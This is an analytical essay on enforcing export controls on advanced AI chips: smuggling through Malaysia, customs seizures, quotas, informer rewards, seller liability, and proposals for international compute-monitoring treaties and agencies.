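The rule's legal basis, a "catch-all" clause for goods that are not on Malaysia's control list, is narrower than the announcement suggested. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* says the clause applies when someone knows or reasonably believes that the goods may help to spread weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* says exporters must give 30 days' notice if they know or believe the chips may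 go to a restricted use. An exporter whose customer in China wants to train a chatbot could argue that it had no such belief. This may be why, more than a year after the directive, The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) said that Malaysia lacked specific laws against re-exporting chips.

Customs officers have used the rule anyway. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur airport (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*). In October they seized 30 more, worth about $12.2 million, and linked both shipments to one syndicate (Associated Press, *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls*, 2026). If each server held eight chips, the two seizures stopped about 800 chips, less than 1 per cent of the 115,000 that American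 officials think have reached China.

Both shipments were only passing through the airport's free trade zone. Officials are much less likely to notice chips leaving a Malaysian data centre, because the country controls exports of AI chips but doesn't require a licence to import them. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Without a record of what came in, customs can't calculate how many chips should still be in the country.

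One rack evidently reached China through this gap. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer that had received it in late 2025, when the permit rule was already in force. Gigabyte said it had obtained every required export permit and a signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations. It has asked the customer for an explanation.

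Singapore and Taiwan have prosecuted people for lying about chips. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Taiwan had no law against the shipments themselves, so it used charges such as forgery. Such charges work well against a shell company that deceives an honest seller, but badly when the seller knows where the servers are going. A transit state that wants to stop diversion therefore needs a law against the shipment itself.

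The evidence is also split between companies and governments. Nvidia and the server makers know who bought the chips, Singapore can investigate companies registered there, and Malaysia can inspect data centres on its territory. Singapore said it had received limited help from the United States in its 2025 investigation of Megaspeed. In November 2026 Malaysia's prime minister said that neither country had sent a formal request about the company. A shared list of buyers and serial numbers would cost little, and a government that had it could no longer blame inaction on a lack of information.

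### Cutting off supply

Malaysia's response to American pressure in November 2026 shows how strongly a country that makes no advanced chips depends on those that do. On 10 November Johari said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation, because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later his ministry announced checks with customs. The American licence rule followed on 19 November, and by the end of the month Malaysia had told data centres that use advanced chips to comply with it.

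The scandal over Megaspeed probably caused some of this change, since the customs checks began before the licence rule. But Malaysia also had a lot to lose. The bank CIMB estimated that the restrictions would lower the country's economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027 in the worst case, where data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of construction is postponed.

A cut-off used as a sanction doesn't bring back chips that have already gone, and it hurts lawful buyers along with smugglers, much as the 2011 boycott hurt lawful Congolese miners. If exporters use it for every lost server, governments will have little reason to report losses.

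A country quota is a milder alternative. The Biden administration planned to cap the number of advanced chips that most countries could import, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before it took effect. A cap limits the damage from corruption because local officials can't help smugglers divert more chips than the country is allowed to import.

Exporters could also link each year's quota to the chips they can still account for. Suppose a country imports its full quota of 20,000 chips, but only 15,000 respond to location checks or turn up in an inspection. The exporters would then allow it 15,000 the next year. This would give the government a reason to look for the missing 5,000, and honest data centres a reason to press for a search. The penalty would still fall partly on innocent companies, but it would be proportional to the number of chips missing. This works only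 if the exporters do the counting, because a complicit government would report all 20,000 as present.

### Rewards for informers and penalties for sellers

The people most likely to know about a diversion work for the companies involved. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay them to report it. The US Senate has passed the bill and sent it to the House of Representatives, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Someone whose original information leads to a successful case would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report.

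An employee who exposed a large server maker could receive $10 million to $30 million from a $100 million fine. But the reward depends on what the government collects, and a shell company may disappear with its money before it can be fined. The bill also forbids employers to punish informers, but an American law can do little for someone abroad whose own government arrests him, as Zimbabwe's government arrested Farai Maguwu. A scheme that expects reports from such people would have to offer them asylum as well as money.

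Penalties for sellers could work even where the buyer's government is complicit, because the sellers are mostly in the United States and Taiwan. American law generally makes them liable only for diversion they knew about in advance. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, a member of the House wants the government to enforce a Biden-era rule that requires chipmakers to check their customers properly.

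Strict liability would go further by fining the seller for every diverted server, whatever it knew. Suppose a seller makes a profit of $35,000 on a $350,000 server, and investigators trace one diverted server in ten. The fine would have to exceed $350,000 for each traced server before sales to a smuggler stopped being profitable on average:

0.1 × $350,000 = $35,000

If tracing improved to one in two, a fine of $70,000 would be enough. Liability and registries therefore support each other.

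The objection to strict liability is that it would punish careful sellers who were deceived. If Gigabyte's account is accurate, it checked what the law required and would still be punished. Sellers might respond by avoiding whole countries instead of examining each customer. A compromise would be to reduce the fine for a seller that reported the loss promptly or had delivered in stages.

### Can the exporter police itself?

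The exporting government also has a financial interest in chip sales. When President Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, he said the United States would receive 25 per cent of the money. According to MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips*, some analysts thought Nvidia could make as much as $30 billion in a year from the administration's plans. If that figure refers to revenue, the government's share would be $7.5 billion, nearly 17 times the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS in 2027. The trade had stopped by December 2026, so actual receipts must be far smaller.

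A government that earns money from licensed sales has a reason to stop smuggling, because smuggled chips compete with licensed ones. It also has a reason to grant too many licences. Other countries will notice if it allows chip sales to China for a fee but punishes Malaysia when the same chips reach China without the fee.

Congress could act as a check. The export-licence bill that a House committee approved in January 2026 would let Congress block a licence through a joint resolution. Its sponsor, Brian Mast, compared this power with the controls on foreign sales of military equipment, Roll Call reported. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and shared a post arguing that it would tie the president's hands on China. The president can veto a joint resolution, which weakens the check. Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to stop a sale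 the president wanted.

### When rivals certify themselves

Restricting chip supplies puts much less pressure on an accused country that makes its own chips. Researchers have proposed several institutions to check on governments. The institutions differ most in how they would decide whether a government has broken the rules.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban the largest training runs and place chips under international monitoring. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. They acknowledge that the political will for the treaty doesn't yet exist.

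*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, proposes two institutions based on nuclear policy. One is an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The other is a supply club called a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant.

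| | Draft treaty | Agency modelled on the IAEA | Supply club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | A technical body; the US and China also check for themselves | The agency | The agency |
| Who decides on a breach? | A council of the US and China, by consensus | A board, by vote, if it copied the IAEA | The supplier states, relying on the agency |
| Can the accused block the decision? | Yes, if it is the US or China | Not at the board | Only if the others depend on its supplies |
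| What follows? | More monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions or force | Referral to the UN Security Council | No more advanced chips until it complies |

### The draft treaty's veto

Under the draft, every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the ban's limit of 10^24 operations, so smaller groups matter less. Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its larger groups, with serial numbers where available, and would then update it at least every 90 days. Before moving any chips, it would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval from the technical body, which could demand custody records and send inspectors to watch.

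If chips disappeared from a declared facility, the inspectors there could notice without asking anyone's permission. A secret facility is harder to inspect. Suppose American intelligence suspects that China has hidden 10,000 H100s, which is roughly the smallest data centre that Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find. The United States raises its concern, and China has five days to explain. If the explanation isn't convincing, the United States can request a "challenge inspection" of the site. But the council must approve the inspection by consensus, so China could block it as one of the council's two initial members.

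China could therefore block the inspection, and presumably also a finding that it had broken the treaty. A smaller country would have no veto. If both powers agreed to inspect a site in Malaysia, Malaysia would have to open it within 24 hours, although it would help choose the inspectors. The draft thus keeps the Kimberley Process's veto, but only for the two countries whose cheating would matter most.

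Even a cooperative suspect might answer too late. If each of the 10,000 chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the hidden data centre passes the limit in about three days:

10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 250,000 seconds ≈ 2.9 days

That wouldn't necessarily be a catastrophe, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they consider dangerous with current methods. But the violation would take less time than the five days allowed for an explanation.

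If a decision is blocked, the draft would let a country with credible evidence of a violation act alone. The country could take "Protective Actions", such as cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes. Outside emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions. The accused country would have promised not to retaliate against a proportionate action. The council would review the action afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably block any criticism of its own actions.

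Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that written conditions may prevent abuse. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 as a precedent. Unlike Iran, the United States and China have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to believe that either would treat a strike on its data centres as a permitted inspection measure.

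Another part of the draft uses the veto better. Before anyone trains a model with more than 10^22 operations, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. If either objects, the training doesn't start. In the Kimberley Process, by contrast, a government issues a certificate and a single objection can prevent the others from punishing it. A chip treaty could apply the draft's rule to transfers, so that chips could be moved only if both sides agreed. Either side could then obstruct legitimate business out of spite, but neither could protect its own cheating at declared sites by refusing to vote.

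### Would an IAEA for AI do better?

The IAEA's board of 35 countries can find a state in breach by majority vote, so the accused can't block the finding alone. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, which later imposed sanctions. This procedure would clearly improve on the Kimberley Process for a case like Malaysia. But the United States and China, as permanent members of the Security Council, can veto any sanctions against themselves.

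Even if no sanctions followed, a finding by inspectors who worked for neither rival could persuade other countries to stop selling equipment to the violator. The Kimberley Process has never had an independent inspectorate that could make such a finding.

China might not join. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely, because of general hostility, China's objections to the chip controls and Western fears of spying. Such an agency could supervise the Gulf states or South-East Asia, but it would not solve the rivals' problem. It would also take time to build, as the IAEA did not agree its standard inspection terms until more than a decade after its founding.

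States can also leave a treaty, as North Korea did when it withdrew from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built nuclear weapons. A country that left a chip treaty would keep its chips, so Scher and colleagues would let the council limit annual chip production to prevent countries from building up large stocks.

### Does a supply club have enough leverage?

The supply club needs only a few members, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in making advanced chips. A customer that launders chips has no vote on whether the members keep selling to it. They can resume sales if its conduct improves, much as the Kimberley Process readmitted the Republic of Congo.

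The club is weaker against its own members. If officials in Taiwan tolerated diversion, the others could hardly refuse to deal with the island that makes most of their advanced chips. But they could still demand inspections. As a precedent, Taiwan admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States, even though it isn't a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

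Belfield argues that a cut-off would work because the best chips soon go out of date, so no country can stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. That is persuasive if the aim is to keep a country behind its rivals, but less so if the aim is to prevent anyone from building a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a country cut off with 100,000 chips could, two years from now, do what would take 900,000 chips today, even if it had fallen further behind its rivals. This is one reason their draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which would be much harder to police than chips.

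Belfield also expected China to need years, if not decades, to make its own advanced chips. Given Huawei's progress, a cut-off would now delay China more than stop it.

### Sovereignty and secrecy

Smaller countries may see these arrangements as rules that powerful countries make for everyone else. In Malaysia's parliament, the opposition politician Wan Ahmad Fayhsal asked whether a trade agreement with the United States could oblige Malaysia to impose sanctions on its largest trading partner, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. The trade ministry has said that Malaysia would need to act only on matters of shared concern. Johari has pointed out that the American restrictions affect only the most advanced chips, so data centres can keep using others.

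The draft treaty is open to the same complaint, since two countries would run its council. Scher and colleagues would allow more members but give each a veto. Majority voting among a larger group would avoid this, but the United States and China would probably not agree to it. Smaller countries might accept an unequal council in return for access to chips, as most states accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their weapons.

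Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets, and AI companies have at least as much to protect. Belfield suggests that inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with their monitoring features. The draft treaty would go much further, requiring companies to show the technical body all their code and data for training runs above 10^22 operations.

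A register of data centres could also serve as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues say that concentrating chips in declared facilities would make them easier to disable if a country broke the treaty. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a comparable risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles first and of the more sensitive long-range ones later. The United States and China could likewise begin by exchanging chip counts for a few commercial data centres and letting each other's inspectors check them. Neither would have to reveal military sites or code, and each would learn how the other behaves when the numbers don't match.
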